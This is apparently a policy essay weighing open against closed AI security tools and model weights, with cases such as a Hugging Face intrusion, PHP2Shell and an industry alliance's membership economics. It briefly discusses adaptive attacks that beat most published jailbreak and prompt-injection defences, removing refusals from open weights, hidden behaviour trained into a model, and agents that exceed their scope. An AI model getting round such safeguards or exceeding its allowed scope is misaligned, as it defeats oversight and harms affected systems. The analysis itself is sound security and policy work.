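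The Alliance's argument leaves out that an intruder who controls a company's network may be able to read, alter or shut down a local model running on it. A hosted model is at least outside that network. The agents moved through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters, so a defender in that position would want the emergency model on separate machines.

A local model, like trusted access, has to be set up in advance, because a company under attack has no time to buy hardware and test a model. A large company would do well to have both, and NVIDIA itself says that defenders need closed and open models.

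### Local control without openness

Suppose a bank pays a closed lab for a private copy of its model. The model runs on the bank's own machines, with no outside filter and no connection back to the lab. If the bank suffered an intrusion like Hugging Face's, it could analyse the log without sending it anywhere, and the lab couldn't block the work. The bank would have everything the argument's first three steps require, without an open model.

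Google, for example, has offered such a deal since 2025, selling Gemini for use on hardware in customers' own data centres. A customer would still need to check whether the safety filters come with the model and whether the model keeps working if the contract lapses.

Openness also doesn't guarantee local control. In the test by Saebo and colleagues, all ten of the MiMo model's refusals came from a filter run by the company hosting it. A defender who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company can face the same kind of block as a closed lab's customer.

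| Arrangement | Can a provider block requests? | Does the data leave the company? | Who can get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted closed model | Yes | Yes | Paying customers |
| Hosted closed model with trusted access | Yes, but it should happen less often | Yes | Defenders the lab approves |
| Licensed private copy | Depends on the contract | No, if it runs offline | Customers who can negotiate a deal |
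| Open-weight model on a rented service | Yes | Yes | Paying customers |
| Open-weight model on the company's own machines | No | No | Anyone with suitable hardware |

Hugging Face needed to run GLM 5.2, but nothing in its disclosure suggests that it retrained the model or studied its weights. Openness mattered because the company could download a capable model immediately, without a contract or anyone's approval. This access matters even more to small companies, because no lab is likely to offer them a private copy of its best model.

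On this evidence, organisations that may have to investigate attacks should have a capable model they can run themselves, and for most of them an open-weight model is the easiest to get. The evidence doesn't support the broader conclusion in the fourth step of the argument, that every critical defence should be open.

### A Chinese model in an American argument

In the Alliance's launch statement, NVIDIA names GLM 5.2 without mentioning that a Chinese company made it, and presents the future of AI security as a choice for "the United States and its partners". Others put much more emphasis on the model's origin. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, discussed the story alongside American talk of banning open-weight models. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen, Tao and Chen (2026) quoted experts who said the episode showed the value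 of China's vision of open AI development.

NVIDIA asks governments not to impose blanket restrictions on open frontier models. A law that banned only Chinese models wouldn't be a blanket restriction, but it would have denied Hugging Face the model it used. Anyone who uses the Hugging Face case to argue against restrictions should therefore be prepared to defend access to Chinese models too.

The incident is also commercially awkward for the Alliance members that publish American models, because it promotes open weights in general but not their models. In the detection test by Garg and colleagues, the four highest-scoring open-weight models were all Chinese. Mistral Large 4, from France, came close behind with 0.68. The best American models were Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, at 0.57 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra at 0.56. NVIDIA, Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab belong to the Alliance,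 but Zhipu doesn't.

The security risk to Hugging Face was fairly small. Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 itself, so Zhipu received none of its data. Zhipu could still have trained hidden behaviour into the model, as any developer could, but people can check a timeline the model produces against the original log. The risk would be much greater if the model could change firewall rules or delete files without approval. Defenders whose contracts forbid Chinese software have had a stronger alternative since October, when Mistral released Large 4 and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month.

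### Whether many eyes make software safer

Supporters of open tools also say that public code is safer because more people can find its flaws. In a Red Hat post, the company's chief technology officer, Chris Wright, argues that open AI tools will prove the most secure, as he says Linux did. He cites the old principle that security through obscurity is weaker, but that principle is narrower than his claim, and he offers no data.

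The principle goes back to the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and a key is much easier to replace than a whole system. The Cedar authorisation language meets this standard well, because an attacker who has read all its code still needs a rule that permits the request. A text filter does worse, because an attacker with a copy can practise against it in private. But Kerckhoffs was explaining how to design a system, and didn't claim that publishing a design gets its flaws fixed.

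That claim is closer to the programmer Eric Raymond's saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Research on code review gives it partial support. McIntosh and colleagues studied three large open-source projects in 2014 and found that components with little review, or with few people taking part in it, tended to have more defects after release. But skilled reviewers miss a lot. When Edmundson and colleagues paid 30 developers to review a small web application in 2013, none found all its known vulnerabilities.

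Having more people work on the code doesn't necessarily help either. In 2009 Meneely and Williams studied the Linux kernel in a Red Hat product. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files that fewer had changed. The extra developers may not have caused the flaws, since files that many people change may be harder to get right, but the study does show that having many contributors is a poor sign of safety.

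The best-known failure is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source library that much of the web used for encryption. A developer forgot to check the length of a message, which let attackers read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys. Another developer reviewed the change but missed the mistake, and the flaw stayed in the public code for two years after its release in 2012. OpenSSL then had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although some of the world's richest companies relied on it. In 2014, people at Google and the Finnish security company Codenomicon who were paid to look for such flaws found it.

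Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who ran xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. After becoming a maintainer, Jia Tan put a backdoor into two releases in early 2024. Part of the malicious code was only in the packaged releases, so a reviewer who read the public repository would have missed it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long.

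Once Freund was suspicious, open code let him trace the delay to its cause himself, and he raised the alarm before the backdoor reached most stable versions of Linux. Closed software is also vulnerable to such attacks. In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds, and it went unnoticed for months, until the security company FireEye investigated a breach of its own network.

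In these cases, people inspected the code because they were paid to or because they noticed something strange. AI makes inspection cheaper, and a model can read thousands of files that no person would get round to. But somebody still has to run the model, check its results and repair the code.

Open code makes inspection easier to arrange. A bank that wants to use the OpenShell sandbox can hire its own auditors and publish what they find, whereas a closed product's terms might forbid reverse-engineering. Until someone audits the code, though, the bank knows only that it can be inspected.

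## The argument that open security tools help attackers

Attackers can download any open tool that defenders can. Critics of open release worry that attackers will test a published filter until they find what it misses, use a bug-finder on other people's software, and remove the refusals from a model whose weights they have. A developer can't recall a release that turns out to be a mistake. Attackers may also benefit sooner, because they need only one working flaw, while defenders have to write a fix and install it on every machine.

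These worries don't all apply to every tool. An identity protocol, for example, has no refusals to remove and can't find bugs. For models, the worry about refusals is well founded. In *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026), Gene Moody of the security company Action1 says that once a model runs in isolation, "safety controls become just another layer of software". Attackers may not even need to remove refusals, since the open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused almost nothing.

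### When publishing helps the defence

The legal scholar Peter Swire started from two slogans that can't both be right everywhere: "there is no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The answers give four cases:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
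|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing |

An army loses by publishing its defences because it already knows who its defenders are and can order them to make repairs. Publishing helps the maker of a popular program more, because the maker usually has thousands of users it has never met, can't warn only the honest ones, and can't make them install anything.

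Swire also argues that secrecy works best against a first attack. Somebody storming a base may get one chance to discover a hidden trench, but an attacker can probe a firewall or a mass-market program thousands of times with little effort and learn from each failure. Because much of computer security allows such repeated attacks, secrets there tend not to last.

In a reader's objection, *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, Byrden (2004) pointed out that supporters of disclosure don't want to disclose everything. A company can publish a protocol but keep its keys secret, or publish a repair but withhold the attack that showed it was needed.

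The security researcher Ross Anderson approached the problem mathematically. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, considers a large program that people have tested and repaired for *t* hours. The rate at which further testing exposes flaws is then roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Suppose that hiding the code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Attackers now work λ times more slowly, but so did the testers, whose *t* hours achieved only as much as *t*/λ hours with the code. The attackers' rate of success is therefore

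(1/λ) × *K* / (*t*/λ) = *K*/*t*,

which is the same as for an open program. With *K* set to 1 and 10,000 hours of testing, an attacker would need about 10,000 hours to find a flaw in either one.

This result assumes that the program has enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one immediately. Anderson says that real systems don't meet these assumptions. He wanted to draw attention to how they differ, since that decides whether openness helps in a particular case.

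In one of his examples, which heavily favours attackers, a program has a million flaws, each so obscure that it would take a billion hours on average to find. An attacker who will settle for any of them needs about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours finds only about 1,000 of the flaws, so the chance that they include the one the attacker uses is about 0.1 percent.

Anderson was comparing open and closed programs, but the same arithmetic can be extended to a bug-finding tool, which speeds up the search of everybody's programs. Suppose a new tool makes anyone ten times faster at finding flaws, and a program has already had 10,000 hours of testing. At release, the expected time for an attacker to find a flaw drops from 10,000 hours to 1,000. It returns to 10,000 once defenders have run the tool for 9,000 hours and repaired everything it found. A hundred machines could do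 that searching in under four days.

The repairs would take much longer. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported by early November 2026 still had no released patch, and an attacker with the same tool could have looked for them. The model therefore gives a good reason to let defenders use a powerful bug-finder first, but not to keep it secret forever, because the attacker's advantage disappears once the repairs are done.

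### Four things a developer might release

People who argue about "open security tools" may mean any of the following. Their placement in Swire's categories is a judgement, and the last column gives the assumption in Anderson's model most likely to fail.

| Release | What attackers gain | What defenders gain | Swire's category | Where Anderson's symmetry may fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity protocol, such as SPIFFE | A chance to look for design mistakes, but no keys | Outside review and systems that work together | Open source | Users install fixes late |
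| Guardrail classifier, such as Shieldstral | A private copy to practise against | A filter they can run, test and retrain | Information sharing | Flaws are related, so one trick may beat many filters |
| Bug-finding harness | A faster search of other people's code | A faster search of their own code | Information sharing | Repairs take longer than searches |
| Frontier model's weights | A capable model that nobody monitors or can switch off | A capable model that no provider can withhold | Information sharing for most software; closer to military secrets where defence is very slow | Repairs are slow, and the release is permanent |

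The protocol is the easiest to defend, because its security depends on secret keys. Attackers could find a mistake in the design, but so could the many companies that rely on the protocol, and those companies have a strong reason to fix it.

Attackers can practise against a downloaded classifier in private, whereas the owner of a hosted filter can count their failed attempts and suspend their accounts. A company can reduce this advantage by retraining its copy on private examples, so that attackers face a different filter from the one they practised on.

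Keeping the classifier secret can also keep outsiders from finding its flaws. Anderson describes the devices that protect cash-machine PINs, which were so obscure that few people outside the payment industry examined them in some 20 years of use. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

### How far open models trail closed ones

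Released weights add to the danger only to the extent that they let attackers do something they couldn't already do. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* in September 2025. The best American model in that study solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

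The gap has probably shrunk since. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model released in July, as approaching the performance of leading American models. Amodei wrote the same month that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones. In the detection-rule tests by Garg and colleagues, the best open-weight models did about as well as the closed ones.

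Those tests measure defensive work, so they don't show that open models are equally good at writing working exploits. The labs also give vetted defenders access to models that the public can't use freely. The most important gap for security is between the best model a defender can use and the best one an attacker can download, and it may be wider than public rankings suggest.

A lead of a few months delays attackers without stopping them, so it helps a bank only if the bank spends that time scanning and repairing its software. By the following year, the bank will face attackers with similar abilities.

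Small open models can already do part of the work of finding security flaws. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE gave other models the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026) reports that all eight models he tried detected one of these flaws, in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest was an open-weight model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, few enough for an ordinary computer to run.

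But Fort's models received the relevant piece of code, which spared them most of the search, whereas Mythos had to find it in a whole operating system. A small model that scans all the code will also raise many false alarms, and somebody has to sort them. AISLE sells a system that does this work, so it benefits from the conclusion that the system around a model matters more than the model. The experiment is still good evidence that attackers could find some of the same flaws even if labs withhold the largest models.

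### Whether published defences hold up

Many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have proved weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 of them, adapting their attacks to each defence, and beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never worked.

The original tests mostly used fixed sets of known attacks, but real attackers change their approach after each failure. A buyer should therefore ask the maker of any guardrail, open or closed, whether testers who knew how it worked have tried to beat it.

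The study is weaker evidence for secrecy than it may appear. Attackers can also send repeated requests to a secret filter, so Swire's point about easy, repeated attacks applies. Secrecy slows attackers down and gives the owner a chance to notice them, but it doesn't fix a filter that fails whenever somebody tries hard enough. It would also have prevented these researchers from showing that the advertised figures were wrong.

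The result also applies only to defences that judge text or resist persuasion. Companies should therefore rely on permissions and sandboxes to prevent serious damage, and treat classifiers as an extra layer.

### The PHP repairs of October 2026

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use them to run code on a server without logging in, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The case is a good test of whether attackers act faster than defenders can repair flaws, because anyone could read the code and many people had to install the fix.

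The repairs began late. Constantin (2026) reported in *A structural failure* that PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since 2024 but couldn't agree on a fix. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) attributes the delay to consensus decision-making and a shortage of specialists. Whittaker (2026) reported in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the early findings also had no known way to be exploited, so they seemed less urgent than they were.

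That changed when the security company Calif audited PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme, and produced a working attack. Barnes (2026) describes these events in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, based on an interview with an engineer who worked on the fixes. Over the following months, the PHP Foundation and the largest web hosts prepared in confidence so that the hosts could protect their customers before anyone published the details.

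The flaws' catalogue numbers leaked early, and PHP moved the release forward. Barnes calls the embargo broken, while Whittaker says it largely held. Both descriptions are reasonable, because people learned that something serious was coming, but most attackers apparently didn't learn how to exploit it.

A few attackers may have had the information before the release. One of the decoy servers that Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the release. Amazon also reported finding several demonstration attacks on release day, the earliest about 12 hours before the fixes were due (quoted in *PHP2Shell*, Tsai, 2026). Amazon didn't know how the first attacker had got the information, or whether any of the attempts would have worked against real systems.

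Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell multiplied once the fixes were public. Cloudflare had counted millions by the next day, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*. Within days, an attack succeeded against a decoy run by a Perplexity researcher. On 25 October, the security company Dream found signs of what appeared to be a Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment linked to the US government. The attackers had combined PHP2Shell with another flaw.

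*PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) says in its headline that the combined attack "ravages servers". The attack is serious for the owners of the 25 servers, but they are a tiny fraction of those using PHP, which runs most of the web. The campaign's use of AI also doesn't implicate open weights, because attackers can misuse hosted models too.

Attackers did start before the public fix, as critics of disclosure would predict, but no mass exploitation followed. Whittaker credits both the confidential preparation and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst, wrote in late October that none of the public attack code he knew of worked. Calif and another security company, Trail of Bits, had working versions but hadn't released them. Nobody can say how much of the good result came from their restraint and how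 much from the difficulty of the attack. If the next flaw is easy to exploit, a leak four days before the fix could do far more damage.

Somebody publicly disclosed a related flaw two days after the first fixes in October, and PHP expected to repair it only on 19 November, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). That gave attackers 27 days with a known flaw and no official fix, although Sanabria had heard that this one was less worrying. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the November release repaired seven critical flaws, one of which existed because an earlier PHP2Shell fix was incomplete.

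A public fix also helps attackers find the people who haven't installed it. Anderson cites the researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that if a program has a vast number of unrelated flaws, fixing one barely makes it safer, while anyone who hasn't updated becomes trivial to attack. Many PHP users haven't updated. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) described operators who, on the day of the release, were still working out whether they ran PHP at all and where to get the update. Sanabria noted that PHP is also built into old routers and storage devices, though he thought those were low-risk unless exposed to untrusted networks.

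Rescorla's argument is a poor guide here because somebody had apparently found or stolen the flaw before the fix was public. Silence would have left every server open to that attacker. It is better to publish the fix promptly and hold back the working exploit, as Calif did. This case supports keeping a particular exploit secret for a limited time, but it is much weaker evidence on whether developers should publish a bug-finder or a model's weights.

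### The open-weights letter and the labs' positions

The public argument has mostly been about model weights. The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) urges American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort. By August it had about 270 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, the chipmakers AMD and Intel, security companies such as CrowdStrike, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz.

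The signatories concede the strongest point against them, that developers can't control weights once they release them and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that more people can find and fix a model's weaknesses if they can examine it. They add that closed models aren't inherently safe, since intruders can breach them. This last point has some force, because if criminals stole a closed lab's best weights, the lab couldn't recall them either, and defenders outside the lab would have gained nothing from the years of secrecy.

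Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Amodei wrote in a 27 July statement that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing to stop criminals. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control.

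Amodei disagreed with its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help somebody make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years at best. In Swire's terms, such a model is close to a military secret. Amodei also worries about cyberattacks, but his argument is weaker there because a good software fix can reach millions of machines in days.

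Amodei proposes three measures instead of a ban: keeping powerful chips out of China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He says testing should settle whether open models are riskier.

A test that treats open and closed models alike could still affect them very differently. If a model turned out to be dangerously good at breaking into networks, a closed lab could add monitoring, restrict the riskiest abilities to vetted users and release it anyway. An open developer can't monitor how people use a downloaded model, so it might have to withhold the weights. That could be the right outcome, but it would restrict the most capable open models, and supporters of the letter have reason to ask who would set the threshold. Amodei mentions research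 into training methods that might make open weights safer, which would give open developers another option if it worked.

OpenAI's position is less clear. It signed the letter, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both labs were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for evaluating new models quickly and getting the strongest tools to defenders. OpenAI also describes open source as part of widening access within that framework, but has not explained how this would work. A company can consistently oppose premature restrictions and support testing. But until OpenAI says which test results should stop a release, it is hard to tell from its signature what it would accept.

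The Open Secure AI Alliance wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", Axios reported at the launch. NVIDIA accepts that people can misuse open models and weaken their safeguards, but replies that such risks "are not unique to open systems". However, a lab that catches a criminal using its hosted model can close the account, while the developer of an open model can't stop the misuse. Open models can be both assets and liabilities, and the alliance's slogan doesn't help regulators weigh the two.

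The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans make them sound. NVIDIA says developers should pair openness with safeguards and rigorous evaluation, and Amodei wants evaluation before release. They disagree mainly about whether a bad result should be able to block a release.

Both positions also suit the companies that hold them. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser, has warned that stricter scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest labs. Swire's follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats security and competition as separate motives for secrecy, and either can exist without the other. A commercial motive is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Revenue also doesn't explain every signature, since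 Google and OpenAI signed a letter that helps their open competitors.

### Whether the case against open weights covers open tools

Most of the case against open weights doesn't apply to open security tools. That case is that models can have dangerous abilities, users can remove their refusals, and nobody can recall them after release. Nobody can recall OpenShell either, but it would only help an attacker confine their own agents. Logging tools and Cedar's permission rules would be similarly unhelpful in an attack. Amodei's three proposals don't restrict any of these tools, and Anthropic publishes security tools itself.

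Bug-finding harnesses are the exception, because they can make a given model much more useful to an attacker. CrowdStrike got fewer false positives from a better harness, and an attacker would value that improvement as much as a defender would. Anyone who opposes releasing a model because it can find exploitable flaws should therefore also worry about a harness that lets a weaker model find them.

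However, withholding a harness does less to hinder attackers than withholding a frontier model. Training a frontier model takes an enormous investment, while a few skilled engineers can build a harness, and all seven finalists in the US government's AI Cyber Challenge have already published theirs. Keeping another harness private would delay a determined attacker only slightly, and would deny it to small companies that can't build their own.

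A developer with an unusually good security tool has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It could first give maintainers of widely used software a few months with the tool and help pay for the repairs. It could then release the parts that find and confirm flaws, while keeping back any part that turns a confirmed flaw into a complete attack. The head start would be useful only if maintainers had enough people to fix the flaws they found.

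Supporters of openness sometimes make the reverse mistake. The letter's signatories expect open weights to be safer too, citing the success of open-source software. Open-source projects earned that reputation with code that people can read and repair. SPIFFE's engineers, for example, can fix a flaw once somebody finds it, and users can install the new version. If released weights turn out to have a dangerous ability, the developer can publish a safer model, but attackers will keep the old one.

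## What an organisation gains and loses by joining or staying out

Anthropic isn't in the Open Secure AI Alliance, but its engineers can still download the OpenShell sandbox, read its code and run it at work. If the tools are free to everyone, it is unclear why more than 120 organisations joined.

### What members get that outsiders don't

Most of what the Alliance shares is available to organisations that don't join. They can use the open code and any guidance it publishes. They can also have some influence over SAFE, its proposed incident exchange, because anyone may comment on the draft. Technical work at CoSAI and OpenSSF is open to non-members too.

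Members get benefits that outsiders don't, and CoSAI describes its own in detail. Its sponsors get votes and a better view of what the coalition plans to publish. They also get publicity, such as a logo on the website, help with press releases and a chance to show their products at events. At the Agentic AI Foundation, gold members get early access to conformance programmes, which test whether a product follows a specification. A company that sees such a test six months early can have a compliant product ready when customers start asking for one.

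The Alliance offers less so far. Outsiders can do much of the technical work through the individual projects, so membership mainly adds a role in its policy work and the right to be called a partner. SAFE's confidential findings would be worth more if the exchange ever starts. Accascina warned in CircleID that by the end of a pilot the evidence would already be "compounding for those inside", so a company that waited would start well behind.

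The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why groups that work for a common good also give their members private benefits. The temptation to free-ride, as in the earlier shared audit example, is strongest in large groups, where one member's contribution hardly affects the result. Olson thought large groups overcame this only through compulsion or "selective incentives", benefits that go only to those who contribute. The American Medical Association, for example, lobbied for all doctors but attracted members with its journals and its help against malpractice suits. Votes, logos and early access to tests are selective incentives in a software coalition.

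Olson made an exception for groups in which one member has enough at stake to provide the common good alone. The smaller members then tend to contribute less than their share. NVIDIA looks like the large member in the Alliance, since it leads garak, OpenShell and NOOA, which everyone else can use. The Alliance has published no minimum contribution, so a company can join and still free-ride. Its long list of partners therefore doesn't show that it has solved the free-rider problem.

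### What membership costs

Dues are usually a small part of the cost of joining. The Alliance lists none. General members of OpenSSF pay between $5,000 and $50,000 a year depending on their size, according to the open-source news site FOSS Force (2026). If an engineer costs $300,000 a year and spends one day a week on meetings and drafts, that time costs $60,000 a year, more than the highest general-member fee.

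Admitting failures could cost far more, because SAFE's members would have to report their own incidents without a safe harbour. Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, told Muncaster that the industry needs agreed rules on liability for agents that exceed their scope. Until those rules exist, a company can't easily estimate what a report would cost if it ended up in court.

Members also risk giving away a product advantage, though they can hold back their best products, as Microsoft has done with MDASH. They have less control over the Alliance's campaign for open models, to which every partner lends its name. According to StorageReview, the Alliance argues that broad restrictions on open frontier models could leave defenders dependent on a few proprietary providers, which a closed lab would find awkward to endorse. Some groups also charge members for advocacy. The *AIA Association* page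 of the AI Alliance, a separate body, says that dues fund policy and advocacy and that members can't deduct the lobbying portion as a business expense. The Open Secure AI Alliance isn't known to collect money for lobbying, so its partners support the campaign mostly with their reputations.

### One lab's choice in numbers

Suppose a closed lab can stay out and use the free tools, assign two engineers to improve them without joining, or join and assign the engineers. The table assumes that SAFE is running and requires members to report to it. The figures are invented and are in thousands of dollars a year.

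| | Stay out | Contribute only | Contribute and join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the free tools | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Tools that work better with the lab's products | 0 | 750 | 750 |
| Two engineers | 0 | −600 | −600 |
| Votes and early drafts | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Confidential findings | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Reputation as a member | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Dues | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| Meetings and legal review | 0 | 0 | −150 |
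| Reporting its own failures | 0 | 0 | −400 |
| Association with the lobbying | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| **Total** | **500** | **650** | **550** |

The lab does best by contributing without joining. The $500,000 benefit from free tools is the same in every column, so it doesn't affect the choice. The quality of the Alliance's tools is a reason to use them but isn't, by itself, a reason to join.

The lab does better by contributing than by staying out only because its engineers make the tools fit its own products. If another company would do that work anyway, the lab would do better to wait and use the result, saving $600,000.

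The choice between contributing and joining depends most on the cost of reporting failures. The table assumes two incidents a year at an expected cost of $200,000 each, or $400,000 in total. If a safe harbour cut that total to $100,000, joining would be worth $850,000 and would easily be the best option. At a total of $300,000, joining and contributing are worth the same. Nobody has good data on this cost, because SAFE hasn't started and courts have seen few such cases, so two careful labs could estimate it differently and reach opposite decisions even if they agreed on everything else.

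The answer also changes if rivals join. Suppose each rival lab that joins makes the confidential findings worth another $100,000 to members, because it reports incidents that nobody else has seen. If *n* rivals have joined and *D* is the yearly cost of reporting, both in the same units as the table, membership changes the lab's total by

300 + 100*n* − *D*.

With *D* at 400, the lab loses $100,000 by joining alone, breaks even if one rival also joins and gains $100,000 if two do. Three identical labs could all stay out because the first to join would lose money until another followed, even though all three would be better off if they all joined. A joint announcement avoids this problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and their rival Cohere entered CoSAI that way, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) reported.

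Rivals' membership matters less if SAFE publishes its lessons quickly, because outsiders then get most of the benefit. If each rival added only $20,000 to what members alone receive, the lab would need six rivals as members before joining paid, but only three other big labs are outside SAFE.

The Alliance hasn't adopted SAFE, so a lab that joined today would get no confidential findings and would have no duty to report. Without those two items, the extra benefits and costs of membership in this example are $300,000 each. Neither choice is better on these figures, though the lab might join to influence the reporting rules before they take effect. Applicants should ask whether they can belong to the Alliance without taking on SAFE's duties, which may be possible because the Linux Foundation calls SAFE a proposed working group.

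### How the answer differs by organisation

**A closed frontier lab** can contribute in many ways from outside the Alliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped fund the $12.5 million for open-source security that the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in March, four months before the Alliance existed. But a lab that stays out has no vote on rules that its customers may later demand. tbreak's *Nvidia and Microsoft Launch AI Security Alliance Without OpenAI, Google, or Anthropic* points out that standards can develop around the labs' closed systems without their help. If a large bank started requiring its suppliers to follow SAFE, a lab outside the Alliance would have to follow rules written by its competitors. For now, it makes sense for a cautious lab to comment publicly on the draft and wait for the charter and some legal protection before joining.

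**A cloud provider that sells both open and closed models** has the best case for joining. It earns money when customers run agents on its machines, whichever model they choose, and customers will run more agents if they trust the controls. Microsoft and Amazon are in this position, and both joined. The main drawback is that a provider hosting agents for thousands of companies could learn of far more incidents than any one customer would. The SAFE draft invites cloud providers to take part. Before signing, a provider should find out whether it or its customer has to report when the customer's agent breaks into someone else's system.

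**A security vendor** gains mostly publicity and early knowledge. CrowdStrike's staff helped draft the SAFE rules, so the company knows better than most which logs and evidence its customers may soon need. Membership sets a vendor apart from its competitors only while few of them have joined. Once nearly all have, customers may ask the remaining vendors why they are missing, so vendors can feel pressure to join even when membership is no longer an advantage. Customers have reason to check whether the rules require products that the drafters sell.

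**A small open-source project** usually gains little from membership itself. A two-hour meeting every two weeks takes 52 hours a year, more than a month's work for the volunteer in the earlier example, who had 40 hours a month to spare. Companies can use the project's code whether or not it joins. The project would gain more from Akrites. According to the Linux Foundation, Matt Wilson of AWS said at the launch of Akrites that maintainers deserve "a coordinated partnership, not a flood of reports". Joining the Alliance makes sense only if membership comes with paid engineers or if the project wants a say in a rule that affects its code.

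**A hospital or water company** rarely has the staff to use free code. Free models can also be expensive to run. A reader's joking comment on the Tom's Hardware report put the cost of hardware for Kimi K3 at $250,000, and the model also needs people to maintain it. The confidential findings would be of little use to a hospital that can't change its suppliers' software. It needs fixes quickly and help installing them. Akrites has promised to work with operators of critical infrastructure so that they can install patches before attackers exploit the flaws, according to the Linux Foundation's Japanese launch announcement.

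A hospital can still influence the rules cheaply through its trade association. CoSAI charges non-profit trade associations $1,300 a year, which is $26 each if 50 hospitals share the fee. One person could then speak for all of them and ask for things the vendors might overlook, such as an incident notice that a hospital with one IT worker can understand.

### Who profits from each side of the argument

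NVIDIA sells chips to companies that run open models and to companies that run closed ones. Models and chips are complements, so when models get cheaper, people buy more chips. A company that downloads a model for free has more money left for the hardware to run it. tbreak similarly argues that NVIDIA benefits when developers can choose among more models and run them on the same kind of infrastructure.

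But Wccftech's *The NVIDIA-OpenAI Fiasco Isn't About Compute, It's About Control* reports that NVIDIA has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. It profits if both open and closed models spread, which fits its public position that the world needs both. The Alliance's own site also says that when many organisations can adapt capable models, "rivalry extends beyond model developers to chips, applications, and services". More competition in chips would be bad for NVIDIA, which founded the Alliance, so the passage isn't simply an advertisement for the company.

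Closed labs charge for access to their models, and free alternatives threaten that income. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. If 5 percent of that revenue moved to open models, Anthropic would lose $3.25 billion a year, about 260 times the $12.5 million in grants that seven donors gave to open-source security. Amodei accepts that a ban on American businesses using open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, but he wrote in his statement for Anthropic that this "has never been my goal".

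Both sides may also want to write rules before somebody else does. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that many new AI security initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments legislate. This could be self-serving, since companies usually prefer rules they wrote themselves, but it could also be useful, because a government that knows little about agents may copy a good industry draft.

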